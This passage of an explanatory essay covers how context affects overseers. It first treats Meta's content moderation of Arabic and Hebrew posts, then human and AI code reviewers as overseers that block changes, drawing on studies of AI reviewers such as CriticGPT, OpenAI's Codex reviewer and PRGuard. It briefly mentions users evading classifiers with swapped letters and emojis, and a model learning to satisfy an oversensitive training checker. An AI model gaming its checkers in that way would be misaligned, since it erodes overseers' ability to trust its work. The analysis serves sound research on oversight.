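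It found wrongful removals and missed harm in both languages, but Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more harmful content in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it searched Arabic posts much more thoroughly. That part of the difference was unrelated to how well anyone understood a post. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

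BSR suggested that dialect was another reason. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, and its Arabic classifiers probably made more errors on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. The classifiers learned from reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers mistook a Palestinian idiom for a threat, the classifiers would learn the mistake and repeat it on posts that no reviewer sees. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers were likely to understand both the words and the events.

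This is a plausible explanation, but BSR did not measure how much dialect contributed. It listed the dialect problems as possible causes for Meta to investigate, published no error rates, and had no data on how many posts in each language broke the rules. Meta was also short of reviewers in both languages when the number of cases rose, on some days to ten times the usual level, and that workload could lead even fluent reviewers to make mistakes.

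In one mistake that is easier to trace, an employee of a Meta contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while updating it from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Users were mostly writing about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and their posts vanished from search results for that hashtag during the crisis. Even a little local knowledge would have prevented this. A second person checking the list might also have caught it, and BSR blamed the lack of such oversight.

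Lack of knowledge also caused harmful posts to be missed. BSR concluded that moderators lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise some antisemitic posts, and that the people setting policy did not cover enough of the languages in which such posts appeared, including European languages with few speakers.

BSR recommended routing Arabic posts by dialect, considering a classifier for each dialect, and finishing a working classifier for Hebrew. According to *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022), Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, was still assessing six, and rejected one.

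### Moderating a neighbour's dialect

The same problem arises beyond one conflict. For the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Their report, *Content Moderation in the Global South*, draws on a survey of 562 frequent social media users and interviews with moderators, company staff, activists and others. Companies often have moderators from one country review posts from the whole region. Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia have their own dialects, and some words mean different things in each, so a native Arabic speaker can misread a post from a neighbouring country. Some moderators handle English posts from anywhere in the world and need only basic English.

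Moderators' unfamiliarity with a language does not always lead to overblocking. Some Quechua speakers told the researchers that they post in Quechua rather than Spanish because nobody seems to moderate it. In Maghrebi Arabic and other languages, users swap letters or add emojis to get past the classifiers, which presumably makes their posts even harder for an outsider to read. Better classifiers are difficult to train because there is little text in these languages. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts working on the same four languages, traces part of the difficulty to systemic problems in how companies build moderation tools.

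JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to posts in their native language. Elswah and colleagues report high user satisfaction, but they doubt whether the approach would work on a much larger platform. Their evidence comes from interviews and surveys, which can show that moderators and users see dialect as a common source of error but can't measure how many errors it causes.

Tonneau and colleagues had trained native speakers sort 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 into hateful, offensive and neutral, with three people judging each tweet. A tweet counted as hateful only if it attacked a protected group, such as a religion or nationality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.50 overall and 0.42 for English tweets from anywhere. It was higher when the tweets came from users in one country and the raters knew that country, at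 0.64 for the United States, 0.63 for India, 0.53 for Nigeria and 0.51 for Kenya.

That difference is weak evidence that shared local knowledge helps people read a post the same way, because each group had a different team of only three raters, this measure of agreement also depends on how common each category is, and people can agree on a wrong answer. The low overall agreement is more informative. The raters were native speakers with a detailed codebook and still often disagreed about what was hateful, so knowing the language removes only some of a moderator's uncertainty.

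### A rule that overrides what the moderator knows

A moderator who fully understands a post will still remove it if the rules require it. Until 2024, Meta treated the Arabic word *shaheed* as praise whenever it referred to anyone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. It made no exception for news reports or even for posts condemning the person. The usual English translation is "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use the word for people who die in accidents, natural disasters or as bystanders to violence, and in some communities it is a first name. Meta told its Oversight Board that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, and admitted that many of the removed posts were not meant as praise.

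Meta's rule required Arabic-speaking moderators to remove a post even when they could see it was a news report. The rule treated every such post the same way, like the overseer that reacts to the word "delete" in every command, so hiring more fluent moderators would not have helped. Meta had begun reviewing the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement.

In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to drop the blanket ban and remove a post that calls a listed person *shaheed* only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an event Meta has designated as violent. Meta had suggested six signals. Meta tested the shorter list on real posts from the main markets where the word is used and accepted it in July 2024, saying the three signals caught the most potentially harmful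 content. It published no figures from the test.

The new rule is harder for moderators to apply than the old blanket ban. Posts that report on, neutrally discuss or condemn a listed person may stay up even if they include a picture of a weapon. Meta pointed out that it may be hard to tell at scale whether a post with a photograph of a listed man holding a rifle is neutral discussion. A moderator who knew no Arabic could apply the old ban by matching a name and a word, but applying the new rule takes knowledge of the language and of the events.

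The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) compared the months before and after the change and found a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The comparison has no control group, so a change in the news could also have raised the number. The count includes both posts that glorify killers and posts that mourn victims, so it doesn't show whether the looser rule let more harm through. CyberWell, a non-profit that tracks antisemitism online, had warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the change would encourage violent content, and had urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its other rules.

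### Too few moderators, and the law

Platforms can also leave up posts that any native speaker would recognise as hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months after being posted, including some that openly called for mass violence. In their main comparison, which adjusted for differences between tweets and authors, hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points. The deletions include tweets that users took down themselves, and Twitter changed owners during the five months, though the researchers think the previous moderation team was mostly responsible.

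This probably has more to do with staffing and priorities than with reviewers' ignorance. Only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and the best classifiers placed about half of those in the top 3.2% of scores. In 10,000 tweets, a reviewer would have to read about 320 to find 14 or 15 hateful ones. If the scores were normally distributed, *d′* would be about 1.9, far too low for the classifiers to remove tweets on their own. Many of their false alarms were crude tweets that did not attack a protected group, or tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

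The researchers then simulated moderators who read the riskiest tweets first, assuming that they dealt with every hateful tweet that reached them. With the number of moderators Twitter reported for each language, they prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets on average across six languages, and Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were in effect unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most of this engagement in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many.

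Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed hateful German tweets no more often than hateful tweets in languages without a law like Germany's, which at the time required large platforms to remove illegal hate speech and allowed fines of up to €50 million. They suggest this may be because the authorities had fined companies for poor reporting procedures and not for failing to remove posts. A fine for missing harm could push moderators towards overblocking, because it raises *H* for the company without changing *V*.

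American law seems to have had more effect in the Palestinian case. US companies may not give "material support" to organisations the government designates as terrorist, and Meta includes these designations in its own list. BSR notes that government lists around the world focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and groups. Hamas is on Meta's list and also governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break the rule by praising something their own authorities had done in government. The penalties were especially severe. Knowing the dialect would help a moderator recognise such a post as ordinary politics, but the rule would still forbid it.

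### Meta's change of course in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says it did so because 10–20% of the millions of posts it removed each day in December 2024, excluding large spam attacks, may not have broken its rules. Meta turned off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, gave some classifiers more information and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It now relies more on users to report less serious violations.

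The higher thresholds were likely to let more harmful content through, but the extra information would not necessarily have done so. The following table shows Meta's figures for mistakes alongside its estimates of how often users see violent and graphic content that breaks the rules.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
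| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | about 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about the same, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The share of removals that were mistaken fell, and violent content roughly tripled, though the new policy should not be blamed for the whole rise. Meta attributes the first increase partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and partly to users sharing more such content, and the latest one to real-world events. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributes that quarter's rise largely to better reviewer training and review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples used to estimate prevalence. If the newly trained reviewers were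 right, the earlier estimates were too low because the earlier reviewers had missed harm. A platform therefore needs competent moderators to estimate how much harm its moderators miss.

Other signs do point to a higher cutoff. Social Media Today noted that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had fallen by 20%, and that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. By contrast, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes an improvement that looks like a higher *d′*. Adult content that broke the rules fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% on Facebook between late 2025 and mid-2026, after Meta deployed large language models to find it, while overall precision stayed at about 91%.

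The base rate of violations also matters, because when few posts break the rules, a low error rate across all posts can still mean that a large share of removals are wrong. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 posts, but about one in ten of its removals was wrong. Users produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion posts.

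These precision figures are weak evidence about dialect for two reasons. First, a removal counts as correct if the post broke Meta's rules, so a news report removed under the old *shaheed* rule would not have counted as a mistake. Second, the figures are global averages, which can hide errors in one dialect just as low average refusal rates concealed the block on biology. If 2% of removals were in one dialect and half of those were wrong, a precision of about 92% everywhere else would still give an average of 91%. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its classifiers' accuracy in a form that people could compare across languages and regions, but Meta declined.

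### Language models and trained moderators

Meta is now moving much of this work to AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages, and that the newer systems understand regional slang and code words better. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, they caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The other successes Meta describes involve scams and impersonation. None of the published results covers political posts in minority dialects, and the systems may not understand every language they cover.

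There are fewer independent comparisons, and they cover older models. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 1,500 videos in about a dozen languages. The task was to spot content that advertisers avoid, such as drugs or military conflict. Professional reviewers caught 97% of the risky videos, and 98% of the videos they flagged were risky. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the risky videos, but only 84% of the videos it flagged were risky. These figures imply that the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe videos and Gemini about 23%, giving a *d′* of about 3.9 for the reviewers and 2.8 for Gemini.

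Many of the models' mistakes came from reacting to a word without understanding how it was used. All six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video called "grass dealer", about a lawn care company. The models generally did worse on videos that were not in English. But their knowledge also helped them, as when all six recognised a fictional serial killer whom the human reviewer had missed. The comparison may make the reviewers look better than they were, because a senior colleague scored them by checking their finished work. Employees of Zefr, a brand-safety company, wrote the paper. The reviewers cost $974, against $28 for the cheapest of the most accurate models.

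Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, given no examples, caught most hateful tweets but with very low precision. All the automated systems in their study did particularly badly in non-European languages. Newer models may do better, but disagreement among the raters limits how well any model can score.

A model may also lack information that skill cannot supply. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a language model judges posts by past usage, while communities keep changing what their words mean. Attempts to fix this by adding context to the model's instructions have had mixed results. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025) gave classifiers the commenter's posting history, the forum's rules and the article's title. This made small, older types of neural network competitive with a stronger one, but it did not significantly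 improve GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old at the time.

Combining people and AI does not guarantee good results either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined posts from Bluesky, a social network that uses both to moderate. The researchers agreed with the network's moderation on 84% of the posts it had labelled as violating. They also judged 35% of a set of "near-moderated" posts, which were without that label, to be unsafe.

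### What appeals can and can't reveal

The share of appeals that succeed is an unreliable measure of overblocking because it depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 30% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 5% of the others do, there are 75 appeals, and a perfect second review reverses 30 of them. The reversal rate is then 40%, even though only 10% of the removals were wrong. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, the rate is 10%. If the second reviewer misreads the dialect in the same way as the first, the rate may be close to zero.

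Few users take an appeal to the Oversight Board, which hears cases after Meta's own process. The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions. At the end of that year, Meta was removing millions of posts a day. Users who don't appeal keep their strikes, and BSR found that this left Palestinian users with penalties for posts that had broken no rule.

Since early 2025, Meta users found to have broken a less serious rule for the first time can avoid a strike by completing a short educational exercise instead of appealing. Nearly 3 million people started the exercise in three months, and more than 80% finished it. Some of them had presumably done nothing wrong but found the exercise quicker than appealing, so their removals were never recorded as mistakes. The fall in appeals that Meta reported in early 2025 is equally hard to interpret, because Meta was also removing less content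 at the time.

Appeals are more useful for giving the reviewer missing context. At the Board's suggestion, Meta now lets people explain a post when they appeal its removal as hate speech, for example by saying that it was satire. The person who wrote the post knows the intended audience and the joke, which a reviewer on another continent may not, though someone who meant harm can also claim to have been joking.

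### Moderators with a stake in the dispute

The people who best understand a post about a conflict are often on one side of it. A local moderator may excuse threats from friends and neighbours, remove an opponent's reasonable criticism, or fear what the government or an armed group will do if a post stays up. An outsider who relies on a dictionary may make more mistakes but is less likely to favour one side on purpose.

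There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers are partisan. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, either in the company as a whole or among individual employees, and noted that staff came from many of the relevant backgrounds. But it did not publish a comparison of how reviewers from different communities judged the same posts, which would be needed to test for partisanship. BSR attributed the missed harm in Hebrew to the missing classifier and the loss of staff. Lenient Israeli reviewers could in principle account for some of it, but BSR's explanation is simpler, and nothing in its findings suggests that the reviewers were partial.

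The evidence on outside pressure mostly concerns who writes the rules. Elswah and colleagues compare TikTok, which adapts some of its rules to each region, with companies that apply the same rules everywhere. Uniform rules miss cultural differences but make it easier to resist pressure from governments and other outsiders. Regional rules respect local culture but can hinder users who challenge local norms that violate their rights, such as a woman protesting a custom most of her neighbours support. This suggests having local people interpret posts but not write the rules.

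Having several people judge each post reduces the influence of any one of them. Tonneau and colleagues had three native speakers label each tweet independently and, where possible, recruited them from different countries or regions. A platform could do the same for posts about a conflict, choosing reviewers from both sides. But three reviewers per post cost three times as much as one, and a majority vote doesn't correct for bias if all three share the same loyalties.

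## Code reviewers and knowledge of the codebase

Software teams routinely have a second knowledgeable person check each change, which would be too expensive for most social media posts. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase usually submits a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of edits, and another programmer or an AI model reviews it. A reviewer who can withhold approval is an overseer, although most of the problems reviewers look for are ordinary bugs.

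Some reviewers see only the diff, which shows the lines a change adds or removes and a little of the surrounding code. Others can also open the rest of the repository, and some can run the code. Suppose a change adds a call to a function that deletes a branch, and the function is defined in a file the change doesn't touch. The call is safe if the function refuses to delete unmerged work. A reviewer with only the diff has to guess whether it does, and may object that the check is missing when it exists or approve the call when there is no check.

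In the narrow sense, a false alarm is a comment about a problem the code doesn't have. Many programmers would also count a correct comment about something too trivial to fix, because they still have to stop and read it.

### Reviewers who know the files

Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, studied how reviewers at Microsoft improve with experience. They asked seven developers to rate comments on their own code, used those ratings and several hundred more to train a classifier, and ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five large projects. About two-thirds of the comments were useful. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32–37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65–71% for people who had reviewed the file before. The share rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70–80%.

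Knowing the particular file seems to matter more than general experience at the company. In four of the five projects, the share of useful comments rose during a new employee's first year, but only from 60–62% to 66–70%. Having edited the file before raised the share by 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the project. Reviewers from other teams did at least as well as the author's own teammates. Bosu and colleagues suggest that first-time reviewers don't know the design, so they ask questions or report problems based on wrong assumptions.

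False alarms don't account for all of the difference. The classifier relied mainly on whether the author later changed a line next to the comment, and it usually counted questions as not useful. A newcomer who asked five sensible questions and made no mistaken claims would therefore score badly. People who return to a file may also have been better at reviewing it from the start.

The study doesn't measure missed defects either. Bird and Bacchelli found in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* that reviews at Microsoft dealt with defects less than people expected. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* discusses a later Microsoft finding that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, and objects that this doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. The same objection applies to usefulness scores, since a reviewer who makes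 one excellent comment and misses nine bugs would get a perfect score.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

Static analysis tools look for mistakes in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which describes the company's practice in 2018, calls a warning from these tools an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. This definition includes a correct warning that the developer misunderstands, but not a mistaken one that leads someone to make the code clearer.

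One of Google's checks, for example, warned programmers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody wrongly complained that the warning was a mistake. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the programmers had used others. Google's engineers rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped, although the check detected the mistake no better than before.

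Google allows no effective false positives from checks that stop code from compiling, and a rate below 10% from checks that post comments during review. These limits fit the blocking threshold *V*/(*V* + *H*). A mistaken compiler error stops the programmer's work, so *V* is high, while a mistaken comment takes only a moment to dismiss. Developers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment, and if too many click "Not useful", Google switches the check off until its author improves it. In early 2018, developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

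A tool can also correctly identify bugs that aren't worth fixing. In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from an older tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix, and FindBugs had no way to detect that.

### When a comment is worth making

A language model can comment on far more than a static check can, so it needs a more general rule for when to stay silent. CriticGPT, OpenAI's early attempt at an AI reviewer, was a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise short pieces of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with paid contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately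 inserted, but it also reported some that did not exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as it did and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The paper attributes the unaided contractors' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

By late 2025 OpenAI had a reviewer in daily use, trained as part of its Codex coding models. It reviewed every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

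*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm).

*P*(correct) is the probability that the reported problem is real, and *P*(incorrect) is the probability that it isn't. *C*(saved) is the loss the developer avoids by fixing a real problem now. *C*(verification) is the effort of checking the comment, whether or not it is right. *C*(false alarm) is the further damage from a wrong comment, such as an unnecessary change or lost trust in the reviewer.

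Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to repair later, checking a reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the reviewer is 60% sure that the bug is real, commenting saves an average of 0.6 × 60 − 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 18 minutes. At 30%, the result is 0.3 × 60 − 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −6 minutes, so commenting loses time on average and the reviewer should say nothing. The break-even probability is (10 + 20)/(60 + 20), or 37.5%.

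If checking took no time, the break-even probability would be 20/80, which is the blocking threshold with *V* = 20 and *H* = 60. Checking time raises it, and depends on how well the developer knows the code. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes dismissing comments on her own code and realising only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. If checking takes an hour in the example, the break-even probability rises to 100%, so even a bug the reviewer is certain about isn't worth reporting. But if the bug would cause 100 hours of damage, the reviewer should report it even when it is only 2% sure.

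Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. The right balance also varies between projects, so teams can give the reviewer their own instructions in a file in the repository. For example, a misspelt comment in a personal research notebook may not be worth mentioning.

### Reading the repository and running the code

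Most earlier AI reviewers received the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues had people judge GPT-5's review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved it again.

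The extra access seems to have raised *d′*, since both errors fell. By contrast, telling the reviewer to share as many findings as possible raised recall and lowered precision, while telling it to report only the most certain and critical problems did the opposite. Trębacz and colleagues don't report separate results for reading the repository and running the code, so it isn't clear which helped more.

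Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they weren't responsible for maintaining the code. The judges may therefore have mistaken some real bugs for false alarms and counted some incorrect comments as catches.

Running the code can settle a question that more opinions cannot. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist. Plausible but false reports also take up maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer program, closed their bug reward program after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports they could confirm below 5%.

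### Useful comments and missed defects

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes on its own. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These rates measure usefulness, much as the Microsoft study did, rather than correctness. An author may ignore a correct comment because the bug is trivial or the explanation is confusing, or may follow a wrong one because a small change is easier than arguing. The seven-point gap could mean the reviewer makes more mistakes on AI-written code, or that people are less willing to revise code they didn't write.

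Around half of these comments would be effective false positives by Google's definition, which is about five times the limit for a static check in code review. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI reviewer looks for harder problems, and catching one serious bug can justify several wasted comments. More than 80% of the reactions developers leave on its comments are positive, but developers who ignore a comment may not leave a reaction.

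A reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real pull requests that had each introduced a bug that was later fixed. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8% of the known bugs. The best systems found about a third. Even that may overstate their ability, because the researchers had removed bugs that they thought a reviewer couldn't infer from the code change itself. Human reviewers had presumably missed all of these bugs too, since the faulty code was merged.

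Using a stronger model mainly reduced the number of worthless comments. When GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini each criticised and revised their own reviews, both found about 33% of the known bugs, but the share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini. Two weaker open models found fewer bugs than either. Revising their own reviews improved both detection and usefulness for all four models, even though the revision step gave them no new information about the project.

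Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help human reviewers and shouldn't decide on their own what to merge. This works only if humans keep reviewing. Trębacz reports that some developers have begun to treat a clean AI review as proof that the code is safe, although OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes.

### Sensitive checkers for training, and time to think

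A checker that would annoy developers with false alarms can still be useful in training. When OpenAI trains a model to write code, automated checks score its attempts. Trębacz and colleagues set these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because false alarms do less harm when no developer has to read them. The checks can also use extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code is supposed to do, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to work out the developer's intentions from incomplete instructions.

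Oversensitivity still does some harm in training. If a model learns to satisfy a check that flags everything unusual, it may start to write overly cautious or stylised code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of checking as separate tasks and warn that one checker used for both could fail at both.

The amount of reasoning a reviewer does also affects its errors. Another experiment limited the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the reviewer could generate as it reasoned, and measured how many known bugs it found in OpenAI's own code. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious bugs. A larger budget mostly made its confidence more accurate and reduced false alarms. An AI reviewer with a small token budget may therefore overblock for much the same reason as one that lacks the relevant files, which is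 that it hasn't checked whether its suspicion is right.

As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, even though the reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that AI-written code may be harder to verify. The test includes only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and a person had confirmed, so it can't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses altogether.

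### When more context makes review worse

Extra context doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight language models 100 pull requests with three amounts of context and compared their comments with those of the original human reviewers. The overall score rewarded finding the same problems and penalised invented ones. All eight models scored highest with the least context, which was the diff and a short summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.19 to 0.14 with related code added, and to 0.12 with outlines of the tests as well. On problems that depended on other code in the same file, where context ought to help most, its score fell from 0.22 with the diff to 0.10 with the related code.

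Kumar's explanation is that the models couldn't keep their attention on the changed lines once other code surrounded them. But even the fullest version had only about 2,500 tokens, 500 more than the shortest, and the models couldn't look anything up. The experiment therefore shows that a small selection of code chosen by someone else can distract a reviewer, but not that access to the repository does. Two of the models also improved slightly from the middle version to the fullest.

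*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that received only the change and its description with the same models working as agents that could search the repository. It used 200 pull requests and 1,505 problems that experienced engineers had confirmed.

| Model and access | Problems found | Comments that matched a confirmed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, change only | 42.9% | 8.7% |
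| Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an agent | 10.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2, change only | 47.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2, as an agent | 3.0% | 9.9% |

The Claude agent's comments were right much more often, but it made about a twentieth as many, so it missed most of the problems. The GPT-5.2 agent also commented much less, but its comments were hardly more accurate. Both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, which may not suit OpenAI's model. The agents' software and instructions may also have set a higher threshold for commenting, so these results don't isolate the effect of reading the repository. In a third condition, Zhang and colleagues added the three most similar pieces of code to the prompt, which barely changed either model's results.

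The agents' low recall also depends on how the researchers built the list of problems. Nearly three-quarters of the list came from AI-generated comments that people then checked, so it favours reviewers that make many comments of the same kind. A comment that matched nothing on the list may still have been correct.

### Security flaws that depend on the project's own rules

Knowledge of the codebase should matter most for catching security flaws, because a dangerous change can look ordinary. Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, give an example from libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines. One function let a client set how long libvirt would wait for a reply. Every line was correct, but unlike similar functions, it didn't check whether the client had permission to change anything. A client with read-only access could set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the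 service. A programmer who didn't know libvirt's rule about read-only clients would have found nothing wrong.

Armillotta and colleagues tested AI models on 35 projects, each with one known flaw of this kind, either in access control or in the exposure of private information. Their system, Antaeus, first selects the functions most likely to matter. It then gives the model the code and definitions each function uses and a summary of the project's purpose and security rules. Finally, it compares each alarm with alarms about similar operations in the same project. If many of those operations seem to lack the same safeguard, Antaeus treats its absence as the project's normal practice and drops the alarm. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7, counting a flaw as found if at least one of three runs explained it correctly.

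| What the model received | Flaws found (of 35) | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| Each function alone | 9 | 2,009 |
| Each function with project context | 20 | 2,309 |
| Project context, then comparison with similar code | 20 | 1,732 |
| Freedom to explore the repository as an agent | 5 | 410 |

Context more than doubled the flaws found but slightly increased false alarms. The comparison with similar code then removed a quarter of the false alarms without losing any flaws. With GPT-5.4, which raised many more alarms in total, context reduced false alarms even before the comparison. Opus 4.7 found 20 flaws with the full context, 13 without the nearby code, and 11 without the project summary. The newer Opus 4.8 also found 20 with the full context.

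The agent looked at less of the code, so it raised fewer false alarms but also missed most of the flaws. Even the full system raised about 87 false alarms for every flaw it found, far too many for an overseer that blocks changes automatically. Some of those alarms may have pointed to real flaws that nobody had reported. The experiment also covered whole codebases, where harmless functions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, while a reviewer of a single change has much less to search.

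A reviewer can also block a dangerous change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that let users resume a saved task by supplying its identifier. The code that fetched the task, in a file the change didn't touch, never checked which project the task belonged to, so someone in one project could open another project's data. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked the change but reported an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem would have left the data exposed.

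CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 dangerous changes but identified the actual flaw in only 16. It identified 16 of the 24 flaws with evidence in the files that the change touched, and none of the seven with evidence elsewhere. PRGuard, a reviewer that Chen and colleagues built to collect evidence from the rest of the repository, blocked 22 changes and identified 22 flaws using DeepSeek v4-pro. The difference was largest where the flaw was a missing safeguard. Both systems blocked nine of those 14 changes, but PRGuard identified nine of the flaws and CodeRabbit three. PRGuard had an advantage because an earlier run of it with a different model had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws.

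Chen and colleagues also compared PRGuard with the same models reading only the diff, on 12 changes that lacked a safeguard. With only the diff, GPT-5.5 blocked one change, for the wrong reason, and DeepSeek blocked none. With PRGuard, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek blocked five. Access to the whole repository was not enough by itself for OpenAI's Codex agent, which reviewed three changes where the decisive evidence was in a similar part of the program with no direct link to the changed code. It blocked the change in four of six runs but never identified the real flaw. A reviewer needs to know which other code to compare, and a programmer who has worked on the project for years often knows this already.

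PRGuard overblocked moderately. On a larger set of 63 dangerous changes and 50 repaired ones, it blocked 49 dangerous and 4 repaired changes with DeepSeek, and 43 dangerous and 5 repaired changes with GPT-5.5. If 1 in 100 pull requests were dangerous and the DeepSeek rates held, about 9% of its blocks would be correct. Ordinary changes would probably be wrongly blocked less often than these repaired ones, which all dealt with security.

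Other studies suggest that context helps but isn't enough on its own. *LogicScan* (2026), which looks for flaws in smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain), had a lower false-positive rate on every dataset when the model received more of the surrounding code and a description of the usual business rules. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examines 5,896 false alarms from several detectors and attributes about 15% to missing context from other functions and 63% to misclassified points in the program. Giving those detectors more files would probably have left most of their false alarms in place.

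Some of what a reviewer needs to know isn't in the repository. Trębacz notes that even a reviewer with full access often has to guess what the developer intended. If a change removes the password check from a page, the reviewer can tell from the code who will be able to read the page, but may not be able to tell whether the team has decided to make it public.

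## Approving an AI agent's actions: knowing what the user wanted

An overseer that approves an AI agent's commands has to decide before each one runs, often with nobody to ask what it is for, whereas a programmer can ask a change's author why it was made.

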